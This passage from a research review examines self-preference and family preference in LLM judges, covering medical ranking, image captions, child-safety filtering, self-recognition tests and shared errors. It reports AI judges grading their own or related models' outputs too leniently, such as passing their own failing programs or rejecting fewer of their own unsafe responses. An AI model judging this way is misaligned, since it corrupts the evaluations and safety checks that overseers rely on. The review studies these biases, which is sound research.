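| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3 Opus | English | 6.3 | 5.0 to 7.7 |
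| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Six others | 7.6 | 5.3 to 10.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3 70B | English | 5.3 | 3.7 to 7.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Itself | Six others | −3.2 | −5.6 to −1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3 70B | English | 6.2 | 4.5 to 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Six others | −1.3 | −4.1 to 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 70B | English | 5.2 | 2.6 to 7.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | Six others | 5.3 | 3.0 to 8.0 |

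Without the two self-judging pairs, the average is 4.4 points, and eight of the ten remaining pairs are clearly positive. The notable exception is GPT-4o-mini, which favored its own answers by 10.0 points but disfavored GPT-4's by 7.0. *PRIMEAPE* takes this as a sign that the effect doesn't simply follow model identity.

A preference for long answers could produce much of this pattern. GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer 11.3 points more often than people did, compared with an average of 2.8 points for the six control judges. It also wrote the longest answers of the five models in all six languages other than English, and GPT-4 wrote the shortest in English. A judge that simply preferred longer answers would therefore seem to favor GPT-4o-mini and disfavor GPT-4. The results for Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 fit this explanation too. Llama 3.3 70B also strongly preferred long answers, and it favored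 Llama 3 70B, which wrote the longest ones in English. GPT-5 chose longer English answers less often than people did, and its largest excess was for GPT-4's short answers.

Length can't explain the Claude results. Claude Sonnet 4 preferred long answers more than people did, yet it favored Claude models, whose answers were among the shortest. The Claude results are therefore the best evidence of family preference in this data set. The published estimates don't adjust for length, so this interpretation is based only on averages. Spiliopoulou and colleagues did add length to their regression, and their estimates hardly changed.

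The medical study by Ansari and colleagues also provides evidence about how judges treat siblings, the other models in their family. Judges favored their own answers by 1.22 places. When the study pooled the two models of each family, judges placed their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did (95 percent interval 1.23 to 1.31). Half of the combinations in that average are a model judging itself, and the other half are a model judging its sibling.

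The two averages nevertheless allow a rough calculation. Let $s$ be how many places higher a judge puts its own answer than the six judges from other families do, and let $b$ be the same advantage for its sibling's answer. The 1.22 figure compares a judge with seven others, one of which is the sibling. If the family average gives all combinations equal weight, then

$$s - \frac{b}{7} = 1.22 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{s+b}{2} = 1.27$$

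This gives a boost of about 1.4 places for a judge's own answer and about 1.2 for its sibling's. If judges gave siblings no extra credit, the pooled figure would have been about 0.6 instead of 1.27. So the result in medicine looks almost as much like family preference as self-preference, although it is an average over four families and could be much weaker in some.

Both figures somewhat overstate how far a judge departs from neutrality, because a judge that moves two answers up the list has to move the other six down. The lift in the experiment by Awuni and colleagues overstates it for the same reason. Llama had the smallest lift in that experiment, which is consistent with *Play Favorites*, where the Llama judges showed no family preference.

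### A judge's own answers

The medical study has the most recent judges of any study covered here, and they differ more from one another than the average suggests. The table compares how each judge ranked and scored its own answers with how the other seven judges ranked and scored them. The last column is from a second task, in which the models played the doctor in 200 simulated consultations, and averages the results after two, four, six and eight turns.

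| Judge | Mean rank of its answers, all judges | Own answers placed higher by (places) | Own answers scored higher by (points out of 5) | Own consultations placed higher by (places) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 2.94 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 2.22 | −0.75 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 1.24 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
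| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 0.65 | −0.09 | 0.29 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

The two GPT judges show by far the largest effect in the rankings, but Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen 3.5 122B show the largest in the scores. The rankings are the better guide, because the score column does not correct for a judge's tendency to give high scores to every model.

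The ranking column can show only a limited effect, because an answer can't rise above first place. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4 percent of its competitors, which corresponds to an average rank of 1.04. The other judges placed those answers at about 2.0, so Opus could have shown an effect of 1.0 at most, and it showed 0.97. GPT-5.6 Sol could have shown a much larger effect, since the other judges placed its answers at about 4.7. The figures therefore don't establish that Opus is less partial than Sol.

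Ansari and colleagues tested several explanations for the effect by changing the judging conditions. When judges had no rubric, on 100 of the questions, the average effect was 1.26 places, so the five criteria do not create it. Qwen 3.8 27B was the only judge whose effect was no longer distinguishable from zero without the rubric. When judges saw the models' names, on 200 questions, the average was 1.15 places instead of 1.24. Across medical specialties, the effect ranged from 0.91 places in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine, no more variation than chance could produce.

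The kind of task mattered more. The average effect was 0.53 to 0.62 places in the consultations, about half as large as for single answers. Another model wrote the patient's lines in every consultation, so the doctor's writing made up less of what the judge read. That could explain the difference, but nobody has tested it.

Models that judge image captions also show self-preference. For *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026), twelve models that accept images and text each wrote captions for 4,500 pictures. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions, once with human captions for reference and once without, which produced about 1.3 million scores.

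To separate bias from quality, the study put the average scores in a table with one row per writer and one column per judge. It rescaled each column so that lenient and strict judges had the same average and spread, then rescaled each row the same way. The resulting values show how highly a judge rates a writer's captions relative to the other judges. All twelve judges favored their own captions. InternVL2.5-8B had the highest value, 3.02, and Gemma-3-4B had 1.37.

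These values show the direction of the effect but not its size. The rescaling gives every row the same spread, so it magnifies small differences in rows where the judges nearly agree. With twelve judges, no value can exceed about 3.3, and a judge reaches that maximum whenever it is the only one to differ, even by a hundredth of a point. InternVL's score of 3.02 means it stood out from the other eleven judges in how it rated its own captions, but the difference may have been very small.

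Koyama and colleagues also report that models in some families prefer each other's captions. For example, LLaVA-1.5 favored captions by other LLaVA models. The researchers suggest that these models share training data and reuse the component that connects the image system to the language model. But some models favored captions from other families. InternVL2.5-8B favored LLaVA-1.5 and disfavored a newer LLaVA model, and DeepSeek-VL2 favored GPT-4o.

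### Matters of taste and matters of fact

Favoritism may be stronger when there is no correct answer to constrain the judge. Pombal and colleagues (2026) tested judges with rubrics of yes-or-no criteria. According to *PRIMEAPE*, they found stronger self-preference on subjective criteria, such as tone, than on more verifiable ones, such as whether an answer follows its instructions. Ansari and colleagues note that self-preference persisted even with fully objective rubrics.

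PRIMEAPE's own results weakly support the same conclusion. Its average effect was 5.7 points for overall quality, 5.3 for naturalness, 4.4 for truthfulness, 4.1 for relevance and 1.7 for safety. Only safety was much lower than the rest, and human annotators called 94.6 percent of the pairs a tie on safety, which left a judge little reason to prefer either answer, whether or not it came from a related model.

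Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed more self-preference on factual correctness than on other criteria. This could be because judges repeat their own factual errors when grading, not because they favor their own work. The researchers also found more self-preference on open-ended questions than on summaries, but they caution that the summarization data are older and that some judges may have been trained on them.

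Judges may also share a taste on subjective criteria that people don't. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges from five developers with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. On whether the language was acceptable, two judges' scores correlated at 0.356 on average, almost the same as two people's (0.357), but a judge's and a person's correlated at only 0.207. On whether an answer met the task's verifiable requirements, the correlation between judges and people was 0.418, close to the 0.474 between people.

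These five judges come from five different families, so family preference can't explain why they agree. Mukherjee and colleagues also report that the overall pattern held when they controlled for self-preference. Their result is evidence that outside judges are a poor substitute for people on subjective criteria.

### Accepting, rejecting and choosing

Many practical judgments end in a decision instead of a score. A safety filter accepts or blocks an answer, and an agent shopping for a user picks one product. A small bias in scores might change few such decisions, or many if most cases are close calls.

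*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on whether judges accept responses to 500 prompts that involve a risk to children, such as a request for help in winning a child's trust. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each rated the responses from 1 (safe) to 5, and a rating of 1.7 or more counted as unacceptable. In a regression that adjusted for how strict each judge was and how often each model's responses failed, the odds of an "unacceptable" verdict were multiplied by 0.70 when the judge and the model that wrote the response came from the same family (coefficient −0.350). If an unrelated judge had a 50 percent chance of rejecting a response, a related one would have a 41 percent chance.

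The paper measures self-preference, though it calls this a same-family effect. The regression has 7,489 judgments, which matches three judges rating 500 responses from each of five models, with 11 judgments missing. The only same-family pairings among those models are the three judges rating their own responses. The regression also appears to treat every judgment as independent even though each response appears three times, so the p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁹ may be too small.

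The leniency changed little in the benchmark's overall ranking. GPT-5.4 did much worse than Claude Opus 4.6, trailing it by 1.834 on the same scale as the 0.350 leniency. But Gemini, Grok and Kimi were within 0.106 of one another, so if Gemini were the only judge, an advantage of 0.350 could easily lift it above the other two. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues largely remove that risk by combining the panel's three judges and giving Gemini a weight of only 5 percent. Opus has a weight of 70 percent, but its failure rate stayed low even in versions of the panel without its vote.

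The evidence for self-preference is much weaker when models choose between products, papers or films. The experiment that Żatuchin re-analyzed showed little or no self-preference, but it compared model text with human text. A shopping agent that prefers descriptions written by any model puts human sellers at a disadvantage, but that preference doesn't show whether a GPT agent would favor a seller who used GPT over one who used Claude.

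In all of these studies, researchers gave the judge a fixed set of texts and asked for a verdict. None followed agents from several developers through shared, open-ended work, such as writing software or negotiating a purchase. An agent doing such work also decides which messages to read, which suggestions to try and when to stop looking for alternatives. Favoritism could affect any of these decisions, or the results of the work could correct it, for instance when favored code fails its tests.

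### Why the figures disagree

The studies differ in whose verdict they treat as neutral and in whether they include the judge's own answers.

| Study | How it adjusts for quality | Judge's own answers | Siblings' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiliopoulou and colleagues | Human scores | Favored by both GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet; marked down by Llama 3 8B | Favored by Claude and GPT judges, not by Llama or Mistral judges |
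| *PRIMEAPE* | Human choices and six control judges | 10.0 points for GPT-4o-mini, −3.2 for Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4 points on average; eight of ten pairs clearly positive |
| Ansari and colleagues | Other judges' rankings | 1.22 places | About 1.2 places, by the calculation above |
| Koyama and colleagues | Rescaled scores from twelve judges | Favored by all twelve judges | Favored in some families |
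| Krishna-Kumar and colleagues | Each judge's strictness and each model's failure rate | Odds of rejection 30 percent lower | Not tested |
| Awuni and colleagues | Outside judges' verdicts | Not tested | 0.067 on a scale from 0 to 1 |

Mixing self-judging pairs with sibling pairs can make an estimate too high or too low. PRIMEAPE's two self-judging pairs have values of 10.0 and −3.2, so a family average that included only one of them would depend heavily on which one it was. In medicine, mixing the two kinds matters little because judges seem to favor siblings almost as much as themselves.

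Which verdict is treated as neutral matters more, because human ratings are noisy and outside judges have similar preferences. Ansari and colleagues have not finished their physician review, so it is not yet clear whether GPT-5.6 Sol ranks its own answers almost three places too high or the other judges rank them too low.

Roytburg and colleagues found that about 90 percent of previously measured self-preference could come from judges being bad at the questions. They checked whether a judge would accept another model's losing answer just as readily, which none of the studies in the table does. Part of the 1.22 places could therefore come from mistaken medical beliefs that a judge relies on both when it answers and when it ranks. If models of one family tend to make the same mistakes, such errors could also account for part of the sibling effect.

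## Can a model recognize its own writing?

Models can usually tell their own writing from a person's, but in most tests they are much worse at telling it from another model's. This matters for favoritism because the best-known explanation of self-preference is that judges favor their own text because they recognize it. Researchers disagree about how well models recognize their own writing, partly because they test for it in different ways.

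### Four ways to ask

In the simplest test, a model sees two texts, one of them its own, and picks the one it wrote. Random guessing is right 50 percent of the time. In a harder version, the model sees a single text and answers yes or no to whether it wrote it. In author naming, the model picks the author from a list, so random guessing among ten candidates is right 10 percent of the time.

Davidson and colleagues added a test based on the security questions companies use to verify a customer's identity. A model writes a question whose answer should help it identify itself. Ten models answer the question without knowing its purpose. The model that wrote the question, which no longer has a record of writing it, then tries to pick its own answer from two, three or five.

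Scores from tests with different numbers of options are hard to compare. Davidson and colleagues convert them by assuming that the model gives each answer a hidden score with some random noise, and picks the highest. Its own answer scores $X$ higher on average. With two answers, the model is then right with probability

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{X}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $X$ is 1, the model is right 76 percent of the time with two answers, 63 percent with three and 49 percent with five, although its ability is the same throughout.

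Yes-or-no tests have a different problem, which is that many models avoid claiming any text. Bai and colleagues used 1,000 texts, 100 from each of ten models, so a model that always says "no" is right 90 percent of the time. The ten models averaged 82.1 percent on texts of about 100 words and 72.3 percent on texts of about 500 words. Bai and colleagues count this as failure because it is below 90 percent. But that is a poor standard for recognition, as four imaginary models show:

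| Imaginary model | Own texts it claims (%) | Others' texts it claims (%) | Accuracy (%) | F1 score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "no" | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Always says "yes" | 100 | 100 | 10 | 18 |
| Says "yes" at random, one time in five | 20 | 20 | 74 | 13 |
| Recognizes its own writing fairly well | 80 | 20 | 80 | 44 |

The last model clearly recognizes its own writing, yet it is less accurate than the model that always says "no". The F1 score separates the two better because it combines the share of a model's claims that are correct with the share of its own texts that it claims. All ten models scored below 30 percent on F1, and guessing can reach 18 percent, so any recognition was weak. GPT-5, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen almost never claimed a text as their own, while GLM claimed nearly half of the texts.

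To name itself as an author, a model must also know its own name. In one of its explanations, GPT-5 ruled out "gpt-5" as the author because it believed OpenAI had not released that model yet. The accuracy figure is also an imprecise measure of self-recognition because it covers all ten authors. A model that identified its own texts perfectly and guessed evenly among the other nine authors for the rest would score only 20 percent. But in this test, 97.7 percent of the models' answers for the longer texts named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40 percent of the texts. Explanations for the answers often linked good writing to those two families.

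### What the 2024 experiments found

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the small Llama 2 7B summarize 2,000 news articles. Each model then tried to pick out its own summary when it was paired with one by a person or by one of the other two models. GPT-4 was right 73.5 percent of the time. All three models were best at telling their own summaries from human ones, but Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When the models judged one summary at a time, only GPT-4 did noticeably better than chance, even though it rarely identified any summary as its own.

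Davidson and colleagues' results suggest that a model can also score well on self-recognition by choosing the answer it prefers. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88 percent of the time, but GPT-3.5 picked its own over Opus's only about 30 percent of the time, well below chance. Both models mostly chose Opus's answer. The pattern was much the same when the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred instead of which one they had written.

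The same habit could explain some of GPT-4's 73.5 percent accuracy. GPT-4 was the strongest of the three models Panickssery and colleagues tested, and the judges tended to rate the human summaries below the models', so GPT-4 would have done well on this test by simply picking the better summary.

A few models identified their own answers more than 90 percent of the time on particular security questions, often because the answer had a stock opening, a refusal or unusual formatting. No question worked well for most of the models, and models did no better on questions they had written themselves.

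Length can be a cue too. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, found that this model wrote longer texts than people did in three of their four data sets, and often longer texts than other models, and that it used length to recognize its own. When they cut all texts to the same length, the model could still tell its writing from a person's, but it could mostly no longer tell its writing from another chat model's.

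Whether length should count as a flaw in the test is debatable, because a model that tends to write at length and uses this to identify its own text is relying on something true about itself. Llama 3 8B without chat training also used length, but on two of the data sets it attributed the longer text to someone else. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that the chat model may have learned during its training what its own answers look like. Whether using length counts as self-recognition matters less for a judge, because a judge that relies on length will also mistake any other model's long answer for its own.

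When shown one text at a time, with all texts of equal length, the chat model distinguished its own texts from human ones 52 to 66 percent of the time, depending on the data set. This measure compares the probability of "yes" on the two kinds of text, so a general tendency to answer "no" doesn't affect it. The model without chat training scored about 50 percent.

Ackerman and Panickssery also looked for the source of these claims inside the model. At each layer, a language model represents a text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers took 290 pairs of texts that the model had judged correctly and calculated the difference between the average activations for its own texts and for the human ones. This difference is a direction in the space of activations. Adding it at around layer 16 made the model claim texts as its own regardless of who had written them, and subtracting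 it made the model deny writing them, each with up to 100 percent success. Steering this way changes what the model claims but does not help it tell whether the claim is true.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later work includes one clear case of a model recognizing its own writing from single texts. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on one-sentence news summaries. The model gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 that it had written its own summaries, about the same for summaries from the version of Llama without chat training, and near zero for human ones. These figures come from one model and about 30 summaries of each kind.

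The same experiment shows that the recognition is narrow. G. had the model write summaries in character and then asked it, out of character, whether it had written them. The probability that it answered yes was 0.89 for summaries it had written as a librarian, but only 0.05 for those it had written as a pirate. It seems to recognize the usual voice of a chat assistant. A Llama judge might therefore fail to recognize its own answer if the prompt had asked for an unusual style, and mistake another model's answer in the usual style for its own.

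In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 25 open-weight models on a kind of recognition that doesn't depend on style. Each message a chat model receives has a tag that marks it as coming from the model itself, the user or the system. The researchers put the same text under each tag and asked the model who had written it. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 when the text had the model's own tag, and at most 0.07 when it had another tag. Seven of the 25 models could do this. All seven had activations that distinguished their own messages from others, and editing those activations in six of the models removed the ability.

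Claude models can sometimes use another cue, their own earlier internal activity. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted an out-of-place word into Claude Opus 4.1's reply and asked the model about it, and the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also planted the matching concept in the model's activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended, which suggests that its answer drew on its earlier activations. Lindsey describes such abilities as highly unreliable.

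A judge normally has neither cue. It usually reads all the answers inside one user message, so its own answer has no special tag, and it starts a new conversation, with no activity left over from writing the answer, so it can rely only on the text. In a multi-agent discussion, a model's own earlier answer may well carry that tag, so the model could recognize itself there even if it would fail to as a judge.

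### Signals that a model does not report

A model that gives wrong answers about authorship may still process its own text differently from other text. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied three small models whose yes-or-no answers were right 39 to 49 percent of the time on average. They fitted a separate procedure to the models' activations, using texts whose authors they knew. When this procedure identified the author and pushed the model toward the matching answer, accuracy rose to between 66 and 88 percent.

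Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models have an "implicit" awareness of their own text that they fail to express, but the evidence shows only that the information is present in the activations. A model may not use it. Activations carry a lot of information about style, so a procedure that reads them can probably separate many pairs of authors. Qwen's activations also separated ChatGPT's texts from human ones, although Qwen had written neither.

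There is better evidence of a signal that affects a model's behavior. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models from different developers read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. They measured the entropy of each model's next-token predictions, which is lower when the model is more certain. Each model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The gap was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. Llama 3.1 70B without chat training showed no gap.

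G. and Lindsey also found that models can say that someone else wrote the start of their reply, but this ability uses a different mechanism from the drop in entropy. Whether a model reports authorship correctly is therefore only weak evidence of whether the entropy signal is present. The experiments also do not show that lower entropy leads a judge to give a higher grade. If it did, the cause might be familiarity with the text rather than authorship.

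### Does recognition cause self-preference?

Panickssery and colleagues argued that recognizing its own writing leads a model to favor it. They fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries, using 500 articles. Accuracy rose above 90 percent, and self-preference scores rose roughly linearly with recognition scores. Better summaries after training would have justified the preference, but judges slightly preferred the summaries the models wrote before it.

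The control experiments make this harder to interpret. Panickssery and colleagues also trained models to pick the summary that was longer, was more readable or had more vowels, to always answer "1", or to answer at random. These models fell on the same line. The researchers take this as a sign that the relationship is not a side effect of training for recognition. It could equally mean that any training in choosing between two summaries moves both scores together.

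This could plausibly happen because fine-tuning can make a model respond to the summaries themselves rather than their order, which can move both scores away from 0.5. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 changed its choice in 89 percent of pairs when the summaries swapped places, and GPT-3.5 did so in 58 percent. Such a model scores near 0.5 on both questions, whatever it recognizes or prefers, because its answers in the two orders cancel out. Both questions also show an article and two summaries and ask for "1" or "2", so a model trained to pick its own summary for one question may do the same for the other.

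The results for individual pairs are mixed. On one of the two data sets, the correlation between GPT-3.5's confidence that it had written a summary and its preference for that summary rose from 0.41 to 0.74 after the full training. For Llama 2, it fell from 0.73 to 0.58. Panickssery and colleagues say their experiments don't fully establish the cause, and they did not adjust for the quality of the summaries. When Roytburg and colleagues later adjusted for quality, GPT-4 showed no excess support for its own losing summaries.

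Fine-tuning for self-recognition also affects behavior unrelated to judging. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studies models that misbehave broadly after training on narrow material, such as risky financial advice. In one experiment, training GPT-4.1 in self-recognition before the harmful training lowered its scores on all four measures of misbehavior. It had similar benefits in two other models, though it was not always the most effective option. Because self-recognition training has such broad effects, it is a poor way to isolate how recognition influences preference.

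Changing the text is another way to test the cause. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports that replacing some words with synonyms reduced self-preference, which fits the recognition account. The researchers then had the judge paraphrase the competing answer, so that both answers would be in the judge's own style. They expected recognition to fall, but both recognition and harmful self-preference rose. They attribute this to the judge picking the answer it agrees with once style no longer distinguishes the two. If so, the judge claims an answer as its own because it prefers that answer, as seems to happen in Davidson and colleagues' experiment.

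*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examines most closely whether favoritism depends on a judge's claim to have written the text. Nine open-weight models judged answers against lists of criteria and separately reported whether they had written each answer. The paper measures self-preference by dividing how often a judge wrongly marks an unmet criterion as met in its own answers by how often it does so in answers from other model families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

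| Task | Own answers the judge claimed | Own answers it did not claim |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| Following instructions | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| Health questions | 1.01 | 0.78 |

In programming, the judges were lenient only toward the programs they claimed as their own. This fits the recognition account, but it would also happen if judges claimed the programs they believed to be correct. A judge that missed a bug might then both pass the program and claim it. There is little to explain in the other two tasks, because the two values for following instructions have overlapping margins of error, and on health questions the judges gave almost no extra credit even to the answers they claimed.

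A judge can probably favor text without recognizing it. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 almost never claimed to have written a text. When it judged programs, however, it wrongly passed 38 percent of the tests that its own programs had failed, compared with an average of 2 percent for programs from other families. The two tasks are very different, a model may recognize a text that it declines to claim, and GPT-5 may repeat as a judge the mistakes it made as a programmer. Still, its leniency clearly did not depend on a willingness to claim authorship. Ansari and colleagues likewise describe the blind favoritism in their medical study as an affinity for a model's own output, not recognition.

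Recognizable traces of authorship can also exist without favoritism. In the story-constraint experiment by Chae and colleagues, statistical analysis could tell the models' selections apart, even though blind self-preference was close to zero. The researchers suggest the traces may have been too faint for the judges to notice.

### Recognizing a relative

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a model can recognize its own family's writing from the text alone. Bai and colleagues gave models the names of other models and asked what they were. Most could identify major families such as Claude, Gemini and GPT, but this tested their knowledge of names, not their ability to recognize writing. Davidson and colleagues found that models of the same family generally gave similar answers, with Claude 3 Opus as an exception. That similarity might make a family's writing recognizable, but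 they did not ask the models to identify relatives.

Correct self-recognition can't explain the family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured, because none of their judges was given its own text. But Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct identified summaries by its untuned version as its own. A judge might similarly mistake an answer from another model in its family for its own and favor it for that reason, though nobody has tested this.

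Zhou and colleagues' results offer some evidence against the idea that related models are especially easy to confuse. Their procedure distinguished Qwen3-8B's texts from those of a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B with 73.5 percent accuracy, but from Llama's with only 65.7 percent.

A direct test could show a model two texts, one by another model from its own developer and one by an unrelated model, and ask which came from its developer. Models from other families would need to answer the same question about that developer, because a GPT model might identify Claude's style as easily as a Claude model does. A model's success would be evidence of a special ability to recognize its own family only if it did better than the models from other families.

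## Why would a judge favor its family when no author is named?

A judge can favor its family's answers without recognizing them. Their wording may be familiar to it, it may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote them, or training data may have passed on a style that it rewards. There is evidence for each explanation, but none has been shown to explain the whole effect. Any of the three could also lead a judge to favor a model that another company built.

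### Familiar text

Awuni and colleagues found that a judge can predict its own family's wording more easily than other models' wording. This is probably because related models learn from overlapping data. If the judge also rates predictable text more highly, it will favor models from its own family, but that preference for predictable text is harder to establish.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed this as the cause of self-preference. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on two models' answers to the same request. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 also chose it 94.5 percent of the time. When people preferred the other model's answer, GPT-4 chose that answer only 42.5 percent of the time. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models they tested.

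That score probably exaggerates the bias of a strong model, because voters make mistakes. Suppose GPT-4's answer is truly better in 90 of 100 pairs and voters choose wrongly 10 percent of the time. They will prefer the other answer in 18 pairs, nine of them by mistake. A perfect judge would agree with the voters in half of those 18 pairs and in 99 percent of the other 82. The difference between those rates would give it a score of 0.49, even though it is unbiased.

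To test familiarity, the researchers used the six models whose perplexities they could compute. They sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers and calculated how often the judge chose the first answer at each level of difference. They did the same for the human votes, because a predictable answer may really be better. A garbled answer, for example, is hard to predict and bad. If judges responded only to quality, their choices should depend on perplexity about as much as people's do. The choices of four of the six models depended on it more, as did those of several Llama models that the researchers added later.

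Wataoka and colleagues then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that did not. When the difference in perplexity was the same, four of the six judges chose an answer about equally often whether or not they had written it. The researchers conclude that judges favor their own text because it is familiar. This would also explain family preference, since text from a model in the same family is familiar too. But the test excluded GPT-4, which had the largest self-preference score, because its perplexities were unavailable.

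The results don't prove that likelihood causes the preference. Training might teach a model to write well-organized answers and, separately, to reward good organization. Such answers would then be predictable to the model and highly rated, but making a disorganized answer more predictable would not raise its score. Noise in human votes also complicates the comparison with people. It pulls the human win rates toward 50 percent, so a more consistent judge with the same taste would seem to depend more on perplexity.

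The regression by Awuni and colleagues also shows only a correlation. Adding likelihood to it cut the family coefficient by 61 percent, and a one-standard-deviation advantage in likelihood multiplied the odds of support by about 1.15.

Other studies find a weaker link between perplexity and preference. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), the judge M-Prometheus-14B compared answers in different languages. The correlation between its preferences and the difference in log perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for at most 16 percent of the variation. Even at the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* reports that self-preference was more closely related to self-recognition and answer length than to perplexity.

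In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested whether the training that makes a model's writing more predictable also makes the model prefer predictable writing. They followed two small model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the raw model through the stages that turn it into an assistant. At each stage, the models wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family.

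Training clearly made the stories more predictable. An outside model found the trained OLMo-2 models' stories 7 to 9 percent less surprising per token than the raw model's, and the trained Zephyr models' stories 24 to 25 percent less surprising. But when the judges were asked which story was better, training didn't raise any judge's estimated preference for the more predictable one by even one percentage point. With only ten writing prompts, the data can't rule out an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most in predictability.

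This result weakens the idea that assistant training creates the preference, but it does not rule out the preference. The raw OLMo-2 model already slightly preferred predictable stories, while the raw Zephyr model showed no clear preference. The main test never gave a judge its own family's stories, so it did not measure family preference directly.

### Shared errors

A judge that checks answers against its own will accept a wrong answer if it made the same mistake itself. Related models are more likely to share mistakes, so the judge will overrate answers from its own family even if it ignores wording and authorship.

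Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly and accepts any answer that matches its own. Two candidates, one related to the judge and one not, each answer 70 correctly. The unrelated candidate's errors are independent of the judge's, so the judge is also wrong on 20 percent of the 30 questions that candidate gets wrong, or six. They choose the same wrong option on a third of those, so the judge accepts two of the unrelated candidate's wrong answers. The related candidate and the judge are both wrong on 15 questions and choose the same wrong option on 12 of them, so the judge accepts 12 of the related candidate's wrong answers.

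| Outcome | Unrelated candidate | Related candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 65 |
| Judge right, candidate wrong | 24 | 15 |
| Judge wrong, candidate right | 14 | 5 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 4 | 3 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 2 | 12 |
| Answers the judge accepts | 58 | 77 |

The judge scores the related candidate 77 and the unrelated one 58, although each deserves 70. Ten points of the 19-point difference arise because the judge accepts more of the related candidate's wrong answers, and the other nine because it rejects fewer of that candidate's correct answers.

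Real models share errors more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random guesses. The researchers also graded the models using one model's answers as the key, as in the example. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and to underrate more accurate ones.

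Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. This matters because two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will agree on at least 81 percent of questions even if they are unrelated. The measure, called CAPA, is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

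Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, meaning the probability that the two models choose the same option if each one draws its answer from its own probabilities. The expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. With $m$ options per question, it is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{m-1}$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the average probabilities that the two models assign to the correct option. A value of 0 means that the models agree no more than their accuracy would predict. In the example above, expected agreement is 0.56 + 0.02 = 0.58 for both candidates. The unrelated candidate agrees with the judge on 58 percent of questions, so its similarity is 0. The related one agrees on 77 percent, which gives (0.77 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.45.

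Goel and colleagues gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions, once as multiple choice and once as free response. They calculated similarity between models from the multiple-choice answers, then had nine judges mark the free-text answers right or wrong without a reference solution. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Some of the higher scores were deserved, because accurate models resemble a good judge and also give better answers. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

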